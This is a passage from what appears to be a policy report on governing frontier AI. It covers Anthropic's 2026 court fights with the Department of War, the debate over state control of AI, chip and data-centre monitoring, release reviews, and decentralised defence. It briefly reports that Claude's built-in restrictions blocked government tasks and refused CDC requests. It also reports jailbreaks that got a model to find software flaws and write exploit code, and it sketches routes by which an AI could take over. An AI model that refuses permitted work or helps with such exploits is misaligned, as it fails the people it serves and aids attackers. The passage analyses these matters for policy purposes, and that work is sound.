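Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the dispute went to two courts because the Department had invoked two different statutes. The statute in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, while the one in the Washington case refers to "any person" who may sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it.

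Lin blocked the first designation provisionally in March and ruled against it on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had no authority to forbid contractors from doing business with it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic showed that it could not access, alter or switch off a model once the Department had installed it, and the government did not dispute this. Lin accepted that the Department could choose another supplier.

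The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, disagreed and in April refused to suspend the second designation while the case went on. In reasoning quoted by MeriTalk, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September, two of three judges upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They pointed out that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from performing government tasks more than once. The argument over the overseas operation had also left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority held that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

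The two courts thus interpreted some of the same events differently. Lin considered an incident in which Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Lin saw no sign of sabotage in this, which mattered a great deal because the statute at issue concerned adversaries. The other statute's broader wording gave the Department more latitude.

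Anthropic remains shut out of the Department's supply chain under the second designation. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that officials were already well into replacing it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the ruling on the first designation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case. Morse noted that it had reversed pro-executive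 panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### The case against an independent power

Thompson published his essay within days of Hegseth's announcement. He begins by arguing that international law is empty because nobody can enforce it against a strong state. He thinks this is why nuclear weapons matter so much, since the United States can bomb Iran but cannot safely bomb North Korea. In January Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson takes the comparison literally. He argues that if AI is as important as nuclear weapons, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the US military, and no government would let a private company do that while reserving the right to refuse its orders. He sees two possible outcomes. Either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and lets Congress and the President decide how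 its models are used, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

Thompson also appeals to elected authority. Congress writes the laws and the President commands the armed forces, while nobody voted for Amodei. He quotes a fuller version from Palmer Luckey, founder of the arms company Anduril, who argues that contract terms such as "autonomous" and "defensive" are open to interpretation, so a supplier that insists on them ends up making military policy. Thompson agrees, but calls his own argument "much more basic and brutal", because it would apply whether or not the government was democratic.

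In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, Noah Smith, an economics writer and a friend of Amodei's, reluctantly accepts Thompson's conclusion. His premise is that if a private militia can defeat the state, the state can no longer make laws, defend the country or keep the public safe. He thinks this is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs. One bomb would not defeat the US military, but the military could not stop the bomb's owner from destroying a city.

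People in the AI industry expect their systems to become at least as powerful as nuclear weapons, so Smith thinks a company that demands full control of its systems is in effect demanding private nuclear weapons. If Anthropic built a superintelligence that still obeyed orders, he writes, Amodei would be "the Emperor of Earth". If several companies did so, he thinks they would be warlords, and elected governments would survive only in name. He concludes that AI companies must either submit to the state or try to overthrow it.

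Smith also worries that a teenager could use an AI agent to obtain a deadly virus. This is a different problem, much closer to Bostrom's, and it calls for different remedies. Licensing the users of AI agents, for example, would not reduce the power of the company that makes them.

AI developers have had similar fears about one another. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) cites a 2017 memo in which OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever objected to a corporate structure under which Elon Musk could "become a dictator if you chose to". Brockman and Sutskever already took the danger of private control seriously when OpenAI was still a small research organisation.

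### Ball's reply

Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump administration, answered the government in *Clawed*, an essay published in Hyperdimensional on 2 March. He concedes that it does not sound right to him for a company to limit how the military uses technology, and that the Department should probably not have agreed to Anthropic's terms.

Suppliers often limit how their products are used. A telecommunications company may forbid the use of its equipment in certain countries, and the maker of a fighter jet may certify it only for certain conditions. Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons resembles the jet maker's limit, because it rests on a judgement that the models are not yet reliable enough. Ball admits that the rules still feel more like policy than engineering. He contrasts a warranty that lapses if a jet flies above a certain altitude with a contract that forbids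 flying it there. No statute distinguishes between the two, however, and both the Biden and Trump administrations had accepted Anthropic's terms.

Ball thinks the Department should have cancelled the contract and said publicly why. It could also have written a procurement rule to keep such terms out of classified AI contracts and subcontracts. Hegseth instead tried to stop every military contractor from trading with Anthropic, which Ball calls an attempt at "corporate murder". Taken at face value, the ban would have cut the company off from chips and cloud computing and forced Nvidia, Google and Amazon to sell their stakes in it.

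Ball objects mainly on grounds of private property. If the military asked Google for everyone's search data and threatened to designate it a supply chain risk for refusing, Google would still own its business on paper, but it could neither set its own terms nor walk away. Ball also finds the choice of target arbitrary because the government had not given the same label to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that he links to China's military. He expects investors to charge more for funding American AI companies and foreign customers to look for alternatives.

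This is a strong case against what Hegseth did, which Thompson himself calls an extreme measure, but a weaker answer to Thompson's main point. If a company's AI really did rival the US military, the company would still have that AI after losing its contract, and could sell it to others. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), Ball also suggests supervising AI companies as governments supervise banks, and giving the state priority access to compute in an emergency. He does not show that such supervision would be enough against a company with the powers Smith imagines. In *Clawed*, he points out that control by the government differs from control by the people, and that the gap between them is growing.

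### Owning weapons and using force

A monopoly on the use of force does not usually require a monopoly on owning the means. American law allows private ownership of many dangerous things and controls them in different ways:

| Technology | Private ownership in the United States | Main forms of state control |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | Common | Bans for some buyers, tight limits on machine guns, criminal law |
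| Tanks with a working main gun | Rare but possible under federal law | Approval and registration of the gun and of each explosive shell |
| Airliners | Normal | Certified aircraft, licensed pilots, air traffic control |
| Satellites | Normal | Licences for launches, radio frequencies and imaging |
| Nuclear weapons | Forbidden | Government custody |

Contrary to what Smith writes, federal law allows Americans to own a tank with a functioning main gun if they register it, although some states do not. This makes little difference to public safety, because the army could easily defeat anyone who drove such a tank into a city. Americans also own far more guns than their police and armed forces do, and the United States is still a state in Weber's sense. An outright ban on private ownership makes most sense for a weapon whose owner could do immense damage before anyone could respond.

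A state can tighten control of an industry after a disaster without taking it over. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government took charge of passenger screening and required stronger cockpit doors, but it let airlines keep their aircraft.

Satellites are the closest parallel to the dispute over Claude. Ukraine's army relies on Starlink, a satellite internet service owned by Musk's SpaceX, which has restricted where and how Ukrainian forces may use it. A reader commenting on Smith's essay disliked this and suggested that a government that needed to nationalise AI should also nationalise satellites. It would be cheaper for a government to avoid such dependence by buying guaranteed service, keeping a second supplier or launching its own satellites.

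These comparisons suggest that a state can leave a powerful technology in private hands if it can stop a hostile owner in time and does not depend on any one supplier. In early 2026 the Department did depend on one supplier for its most sensitive work. Hegseth told Anthropic that there were many other vendors, but Ball notes that until very recently Claude was the only language model available for classified tasks. The agreement with OpenAI gave the Department an alternative without the government taking over either company. No AI company could have defeated the army, either. Thompson writes that current models are "obviously not yet so powerful that they rival the U.S. military". Smith could fairly answer that a government that waits until a company can defeat its army has waited too long. That is a good reason to inspect AI companies and prepare legal powers to intervene before they reach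 that point, but it does not settle whether the government should also own them.

Declining to supply force is also different from using it. An engineer who will not design missiles does not weaken the state's monopoly. A supplier has more power over an army that already relies on its product in the middle of an operation, which is what the Department feared. Lin's finding that Anthropic could not switch off an installed model addresses much of this concern, but a model might still refuse a task because of how its developer trained it. The Department can test each new model for such refusals before using it. No test will find all of them, which is a sound reason for an army to choose its suppliers carefully but does not justify telling other companies to stop buying from a supplier the army has rejected.

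### A prediction or a justification?

According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), Thompson means to describe how power works, not to endorse the Department's conduct. But he also gives his own views in the essay. He writes that he would rather the US government held such power than Amodei, and he calls for new laws and more accountable oversight to deal with AI surveillance.

The argument only partly predicts the events of 2026. The government reacted fiercely when Anthropic refused its terms, and in June it forced two of the company's models off the market for a time. But a government that saw frontier AI as a nuclear weapon would presumably have wanted control of every company that made it. Instead, the government singled out Anthropic and signed a new agreement with OpenAI. News reports cited in Lin's ruling indicate that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department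 of War, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April. The state was also divided, since one federal court struck down much of what another part of the government had done.

Superior strength alone does not justify state control of AI. A criminal gang might also be able to seize an AI company, and it would have no right to do so. Elected authority is a better justification. Readers disagreed sharply about which of the two Thompson was offering. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, took the essay as a case against rule by corporations, and quoted the journalist Nilay Patel, who called it a "full-throated case for fascism". Gruber also complained that Congress was missing from the affair. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the Department's side, likewise says in *In Claude We Trust?* that setting the terms of war is the job of the federal government, "including Congress". But the demand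 for "any lawful use" came from a memorandum by Hegseth, and an official who goes beyond what Congress has authorised cannot claim its authority.

A lawless government therefore weakens the democratic argument but not the prediction, since such a government is, if anything, more likely to seize what it wants. If Lin is right, winning an election did not entitle the administration to punish a critic. Amodei would still have no authority over military policy, but the company would keep its ordinary right to refuse a sale, and the government could buy elsewhere. Another reader of Smith's essay warned that a looser rule might let a Democratic president ruin SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril too, by declaring them supply chain risks.

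The argument is also harder to apply to a general-purpose tool. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so governments can lock it away with little effect on everyone else. The model that helps plan a military operation can also write software for a bank or summarise medical research. A state that owned all such models would control a large part of ordinary work along with the means of violence. Smith recognises this difficulty and compares AI agents with cars, which people can use to kill but the economy cannot do without.

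Thompson favours open-source models over confining AI to a few holders, because he thinks the best defence against AI will be more AI. He also wants Anthropic to obey the government, which is a much narrower demand than a state monopoly on AI. But his support for open models and his demand for obedience are hard to reconcile for long. If AI does become as powerful as nuclear weapons and anyone can download it, Anthropic's obedience will not preserve the supremacy that he expects the government to fight for.

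## Can a government control generative AI in practice?

A government can try to control generative AI at six points: the chips, the data centres that house them, the training of a model, its release, access to a model on a company's servers, and the ownership of the company. Early control reduces later work, because a government that decides who gets chips has fewer developers to watch. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the government cannot take them back at any of these points.

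In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they later decide to. Barnett considers a plan modelled on the international agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed, which would cap the scale of training, restrict some research and leave existing models in use. To enforce the cap, states would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and check one another's compliance. Barnett assumes that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous.

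### Chips

Governments can control generative AI most easily at the points in its supply chain where there are few companies. A few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and they rely on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this supply chain with that of nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive nuclear goods that exporting countries jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

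To use this advantage, a government has to know who buys each chip and where the chip goes afterwards. The government can refuse export licences, and Barnett wants it to require that new chips work only if they prove their location. Belfield proposes a treaty under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have an identity number in a registry, and auditors would check a random sample.

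Export controls on chips can fail because a foreign developer can rent computing power in someone else's data centre instead of importing chips. The rules Belfield sets out would therefore require American companies to report large computing jobs run for foreign customers in data centres the companies own.

Smuggling is harder to detect. Barnett notes that smuggled chips may leave no formal payment or shipping records for investigators to trace. Even if only a small share of chips went missing, the number could be large enough to matter. If the world had ten million advanced chips and governments tracked 99 percent of them, the other 100,000 could still train a frontier model if someone brought them together.

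Governments may cause some of the leakage themselves. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban could stockpile chips or refuse to count those in military data centres.

### Data centres

A data centre large enough for frontier training is hard to hide. Belfield estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Satellite images and electricity records can help inspectors find such a site, but they do not show what the chips are doing.

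A government can require operators to report on their customers and admit auditors. In one scheme Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the customer's data.

Monitoring for an international agreement would also have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) and withstand tampering by a state. Barnett says the existing methods are still prototypes. If rivals did not trust these methods, each side could switch off its chips and let the other's inspectors confirm that they had no power, but then nobody could use the chips for anything else. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.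 Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept the equivalent for AI today, but might if they came to fear a race to catastrophe.

### Training runs

Regulators cannot inspect a model's abilities before it exists, so they use the amount of computing in its training as a rough guide to its danger. A common threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to notify the government of training runs above that threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

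Belfield suggests that such a rule could become stricter in stages. At first, a company would only give notice of a training run. Later it would have to submit evidence that the run will be acceptably safe, and eventually it would need approval, as it would for a rocket launch or certain biological experiments. The government could also set security standards to stop thieves from copying the model's weights during training. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels, and a company needs to meet the third to stop criminal syndicates or disloyal employees. When Belfield wrote, no AI company met that level, and protection against a hostile state requires a higher one.

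The threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and inspectors ignore groups of fewer than 100, a thousandfold improvement would put the model within reach of an unmonitored group. That would take a little over six years at the slowest estimated rate and about 20 months at the fastest.

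A developer might already be able to avoid monitoring through distributed training, which splits a run among many small sites connected by the internet. Frontier companies continue to publish research on this method. Regulators could lower the size at which they begin monitoring a site, or ask internet providers to look for the traffic that distributed training produces, but a competent adversary might disguise that traffic. A model can also become more capable after training if its user gives it more computing time for each task.

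Barnett therefore thinks a restraint lasting more than a few months would require limits on research itself. Governments might track leading researchers and regularly interview them about their work. Few people can currently make meaningful advances at the frontier, so others might notice if a secret project recruited them. This way of detecting secret projects would disappear if AI systems took over the research.

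### How governments could lose control

Barnett identifies 15 developments that would make restraint harder and judges how reversible each would be.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Tampering with monitoring |
| Training limits | More efficient training; new methods and heavier use of computing after training | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | |
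| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without human help | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; a more divided world or a US–China war | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

These developments can reinforce one another. Smuggled chips become more useful as training becomes more efficient, and companies gain political influence when the public depends on AI. The table shows one researcher's judgement and gives no probabilities. Some entries are speculative. For example, Barnett thinks a new way of making chips without today's enormous factories is unlikely to arrive soon.

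Preventing the training of a dangerous model is especially important because training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a single group of a few chips. Serving millions of customers still takes large data centres, but an attacker may need to run only one copy. If a government failed to prevent the training, it would have to watch far more places where the model might run.

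Deleting the model would not restore the situation that existed before it was trained. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training leaves many copies on different machines, and developers also save intermediate versions. A company could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a foreign government.

Barnett concludes that governments should act before they know exactly where the point of no return is, but does not recommend a halt. Under the recommendations, governments would find existing chips, keep chip production concentrated, fund better monitoring, require companies to report dangerous capabilities, and begin exchanging information with rivals.

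This is a good case for preparing early, but the plan may become more intrusive. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help build a directly harmful successor, or if someone could modify it to do so. Companies are already racing to automate AI research. By this definition, governments may soon face models they cannot safely leave in public use. The plan would then require monitoring even small groups of chips.

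### Release decisions

The United States has focused on the period before a model is released. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. The NSA and other agencies make that judgement using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers may then submit a covered model to the voluntary 30-day review and work with the government to choose which trusted partners receive it first.

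A company can refuse to hand over its model but cannot opt out of the classification, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute notes (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). The company may never see the test results, because officials share them only "as appropriate".

According to Just Security, a legal and policy forum, the administration could not lawfully have made the review a mandatory licence without a statute, and courts would have blocked any attempt. But in practice, the government gained much of the same power without a licence. On 26 June, two weeks after the export controls on Fable 5, OpenAI announced that it would show its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. By 8 July, the administration had reportedly given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

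The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this is effectively licensing. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but its main evidence is OpenAI's account of the request. It fears that a president could secretly favour a political party or a company in which the president's family had invested. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

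Companies go along with requests that may have no legal force partly because they fear harsher measures, but Leicht adds that some are also alarmed by their own models. The government also stopped Anthropic from widening access to Project Glasswing, the company's programme for giving selected organisations its strongest models for cyberdefence. Informality has made the system fast but also fragile, because a company with enough money and a good legal case could still refuse, and nobody knows how a court would rule.

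The administration finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments. Secrecy may protect details of the hacking tests, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government treats competitors alike.

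The larger gap concerns open-weight models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), companies submit closed models for review, but the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, said the framework was never meant to deal with Chinese open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. The administration has also considered making American firms that host Chinese models liable for security breaches, or blocking business with the developers. Such rules could keep American companies from using a model, but they would not stop a criminal who had already downloaded it.

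China's government has more power over that supply, since it could order developers such as Moonshot to stop publishing weights. Beijing would therefore partly determine how long an American monopoly lasted.

### Access to hosted models

When a model runs on its developer's servers, a government can order the developer to cut off users at any time. But the government has to know which uses are dangerous and who is behind each account, and the dispute over Fable 5 showed how difficult both can be to determine.

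Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of this and imposed export controls three days after the model's release. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write code demonstrating the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

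Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the comparison is right, the order withheld an ability that people could easily get elsewhere. The government could take a leading model off the market within hours, but it had no agreed scale for judging whether a jailbreak was serious enough to justify that. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it requires from an attacker, and how easily others can find it.

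The government did get changes. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and a large allocation of computing power. Anthropic had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to reporting cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

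Nationality was a poor basis for control because Anthropic could not reliably check it in real time, so it shut out everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that a business customer may connect a model to its sales software or to an agent that passes on requests automatically, so a foreign employee could use the model without logging in to it. The government first restored access through a list of approved users, letting more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June.

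Even an approved customer can leak a model's abilities through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the larger model's answers. The company that runs the larger model can look for suspicious patterns of use, but Leicht notes that it can promise only to slow the copying, which may not satisfy an intelligence agency.

### Ownership

A government could avoid bargaining with companies by owning them, though the proposals differ greatly in how much control they would bring. The 50 percent public stake that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed might let officials block a release, depending on the voting rights, but it would also give the state a financial interest in selling more AI. Buying shares need not bring any control. The US government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 without taking a seat on the board.

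Buying half of Anthropic alone would cost the state over $480 billion at the $965 billion valuation that Bove gives for May 2026. Spencer Ackerman's plan to confiscate the companies would avoid that cost but lead to a court fight. Neither plan would stop researchers from resigning or give the government control over developers abroad.

A government could also take control without changing who owns the companies. Under the Defense Production Act, a US president can control the distribution of essential materials and make companies accept contracts needed for national defence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that a president might use these powers to reserve so many chips for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this, especially without support from Congress or the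 courts.

### One project or several?

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work, in a single government project. The report asks how to make such a project less dangerous and proposes seven safety features:

1. Technical staff report dangerous abilities quickly and have protected ways to dissent.
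2. Staff and leaders can both halt the work, and each new stage requires evidence that it is safe.
3. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approves or rejects major decisions.
4. Internal auditors and a separate risk team check the people who manage the risks.
5. A geopolitics division follows rival projects and prepares for crises such as theft of the weights or an internal seizure of power.
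6. A dedicated group develops ways to verify an international agreement.
7. The board sets limits on how far AI systems may conduct the research themselves.

The reporting system is the most developed part. Staff would report on a regular schedule, whenever the computing behind a model grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. Hastings-Woodhouse bases the emergency reports on a US intelligence network created in 1959, which in its first year cut the time for critical warnings to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

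Fast reporting helps only if the people at the top are willing to stop. The board is the best safeguard against leaders who won't stop, because its authority would come from Congress. But most of the other checks are inside the project, and a president determined to win a race could pressure everyone who works there.

Belfield prefers a partnership between companies and a group of allied governments led by the United States. It would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot succeeded, gradually absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield expects the partnership to be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one state or by technology companies. Belfield also cites cost, since frontier training may eventually become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states.

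A single project would end the race between Western companies and give security staff fewer sites to protect. But a thief who broke in would find everything in one place, and the project's mistakes would affect all frontier AI development in the West at once. RAND research cited by Hastings-Woodhouse found that companies may need government help to protect their model weights from determined states. Governments can give several companies that help without merging them.

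Rivals might sabotage the project before it finishes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that any state that seems close to dominating the world through AI will face sabotage, because its project would threaten its rivals' survival whether it succeeded or lost control of its AI. Another government could secretly spoil its training runs, attack its computers or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes the position of the leading powers.

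Their strategy keeps states in competition but discourages any of them from trying to win outright. To make the threats safer, they recommend clear warnings before each escalation, more openness about data centres, and building those centres far from cities. Besides deterring each other, governments would keep AI chips and model weights away from terrorists, and companies would screen for malicious use.

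This kind of deterrence avoids the need for a world authority, but it works only if each side can recognise a dangerous project in time and has a target to attack. Distributed training and hidden data centres would make both harder. A state might also mistake an ordinary commercial model for a bid for dominance. Barnett's plan uses inspections to address that uncertainty and keeps force as a last resort against states that break the agreement. A Western project would need a similar agreement with China, which would otherwise have a strong reason to sabotage the project.

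### How long would a monopoly last?

Open-weight models limit how long any state could keep a capability to itself. Leicht expects that, unless someone intervenes, open models running on consumer hardware will eventually pose the same dangers as today's frontier models.

Suppose a comparable open model appears three months after the public release of a closed one. A government that took over every closed developer would keep a new capability to itself for about three months, after which anyone with suitable hardware could download something similar. A 30-day review would take up a third of that time. If China stopped its developers from publishing weights, the delay would grow, but only until open models from other countries caught up.

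The real lead would be somewhat longer, because companies have their best models before the public does. Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April and gave it to selected partners, about two months before the public could use Fable 5. Any single figure for the gap is also an average, and an open model could catch up sooner in some dangerous skills than in others.

More importantly, the gap depends on leaks that a government might be able to close. Axios reported that US officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models, and smuggled chips may also help rivals catch up. A government that stopped both might gain more time. But if it also halted its own developers, their rivals would eventually catch up. A halt therefore has to bind every developer near the frontier, which is why Barnett insists on an international agreement.

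Leicht argues that a state could use AI to protect its lead. It could use the most advanced systems to detect developers who were catching up, monitor how people make and use chips, and speed up its own research. If it also controlled the chips, it might be able to restrict everyone else's AI. Earlier technologies offered no such advantage. A ruler could not, for example, use a printing press to stop other people from printing.

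This is plausible within one country, where the state can inspect data centres and punish those who evade the rules. It is much less certain across borders. China has its own developers, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage an American attempt to lock in a permanent lead. The same research that strengthened the monitors could also make dangerous models cheaper to train, so the state would have to keep its discoveries from leaking as well.

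A government's growing lead in AI would not make older models harmless. A government with far better AI might repair software faster than hackers using last year's model could attack it. But if a published model could already guide someone through making a deadly pathogen, it would remain just as useful for that, no matter how much better the government's AI became.

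## What is decentralised defence, and when can it work?

Decentralised defence is protection supplied by many independent actors with no single controller. Software companies can repair flaws, building owners can filter the air, DNA suppliers can check their customers, and hospitals can keep generators for power cuts. A society can use such measures to try to make a dangerous AI capability less useful to attackers, even if the capability will spread whatever governments do. Advocates of decentralised defence disagree about how much help it needs from the state.

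### Buterin's d/acc

The best-known programme is d/acc. The "d" stands for several words, including decentralised, democratic and defensive, and "acc" stands for acceleration. Buterin (2025) describes the aim in *d/acc* as building technology that makes defence easier relative to attack, without giving central authorities more power.

Decentralised defence falls into four domains. Physical defence includes solar panels and batteries, which can keep a town running if the grid fails. Biological defence includes cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and vaccines that anyone may copy. Cyber defence means computers that are hard to break into. Information defence means tools that help people judge what is true, such as Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts. The last three domains match the ways Buterin thinks an AI might take over the world: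 by releasing a plague, hacking computers, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another.

Buterin illustrates the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. In his scenario, sewage monitoring has already helped stop two outbreaks. When a new virus appears, people update their pocket air testers to detect it, and any modern medical facility can expect instructions for making a vaccine within weeks. Most buildings filter their air. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when a tester beeps and stay at home if infected, which is enough to make the disease die out in two months.

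Buterin also makes a political argument for defence. He thinks free and decentralised societies do best where people can protect themselves easily. Where attack is easy, he expects either constant danger or a protector who takes power and never gives it up. But strong defences can also serve a tyrant, just as medieval castles protected the lords who owned them. This is why d/acc favours tools that ordinary people can own and inspect.

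He distrusts central control partly because central authorities can be the source of the danger. Several governments funded risky virus research that may have started the Covid pandemic, he writes, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spread through the air. The second example is stronger, because scientists still dispute the virus's origin.

#### What Buterin concedes

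The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who expect superintelligence within about six years. They told him that air filters and secure software would arrive too late, so governments also had to slow down dangerous work. He accepted that his original essay had offered no specific way to do this, and he then proposed two ways.

The first is legal liability for harm, which could extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If that were not enough, he would support a "soft pause", meaning the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. To keep working, every industrial AI chip would need a weekly signature from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not switch off one country's data centres and spare another's,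 or make an exception for an army. Consumer devices would be exempt.

This is a large concession to central action. Governments would have to make chipmakers install the mechanism, and any one of the three bodies could halt most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. The design limits that power because the bodies could not exempt anyone from a halt. Buterin regards both liability and the pause as stopgaps. He expects that laptops will probably be able to do in five years what supercomputers can do today, so the pause is only useful if people spend the time building defences.

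His later statements are consistent with this view. Coinspeaker (2026) reported that in February 2026 he warned against the unchecked speed of AI development and wanted Ethereum to steer it towards decentralised systems whose behaviour people can verify. In May, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discussed "sanctuary technology", which provides safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom.

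### One attack, three chances to limit it

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) offer a framework for working out where a technology would interrupt an attack. They distinguish measures that change what AI can do or who can get it from *adaptation*, which reduces the harm done by AI that people already have. They think the first kind will become harder as costs fall. The computing to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing than GPT-3 had needed.

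Adaptation can avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy its effects. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a spear phishing attack on an arms manufacturer, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages tailored to particular people.

| Stage of the attack | What happens | What defenders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to the company's staff | **Avoid:** make staff names and contact details harder to find, and make punishment likely enough to deter |
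| Initial harm | An employee falls for an email, and the criminal gets into secret files | **Defend:** train staff, flag suspicious emails, and let only a few people open the files, with a colleague's approval |
| Impact | The criminal sells a weapon design to a foreign state, which copies it or learns its weaknesses | **Remedy:** plant false documents among the real ones, and discourage experts who could fill the gaps from working for that state |

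For an attack on a power grid, the remedies would include backup power for hospitals and regular practice in restarting the grid.

The simple model of risk set out earlier leaves out the framework's remedies. It counts every attempt that gets past the defenders as a catastrophe, but a good remedy can stop a successful attack from becoming one. If remedies contain a share *r* of successful attacks, one holder's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe falls from *p*(1 − *d*) to *p*(1 − *d*)(1 − *r*). Suppose a million holders would otherwise make one attempt a year between them. If avoidance deters 90 percent of attempts, defence stops 90 percent of the rest, and remedies contain 90 percent of the successes, the yearly risk of a catastrophe is about 0.1 percent. A single layer would have to stop 99.9 percent of attempts to do as well.

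The multiplication works only if the layers fail independently. A cyberattack that cut off a city's electricity might also disable the communications that repair crews need. Remedies can also do little about some harms, such as deaths in a pandemic.

Bernardi and colleagues do not expect adaptation to happen by itself. British pedestrians became safer partly because of speed limits and road-safety campaigns, and societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking. They want governments to pay for risk assessment, set up systems for reporting incidents, outlaw some harmful uses and encourage AI companies to give defenders good tools. Anderljung, who co-wrote that paper, and Hazell argue in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that restrictions on some capabilities, such as access controls, will probably become more necessary as AI improves.

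### How long defenders have

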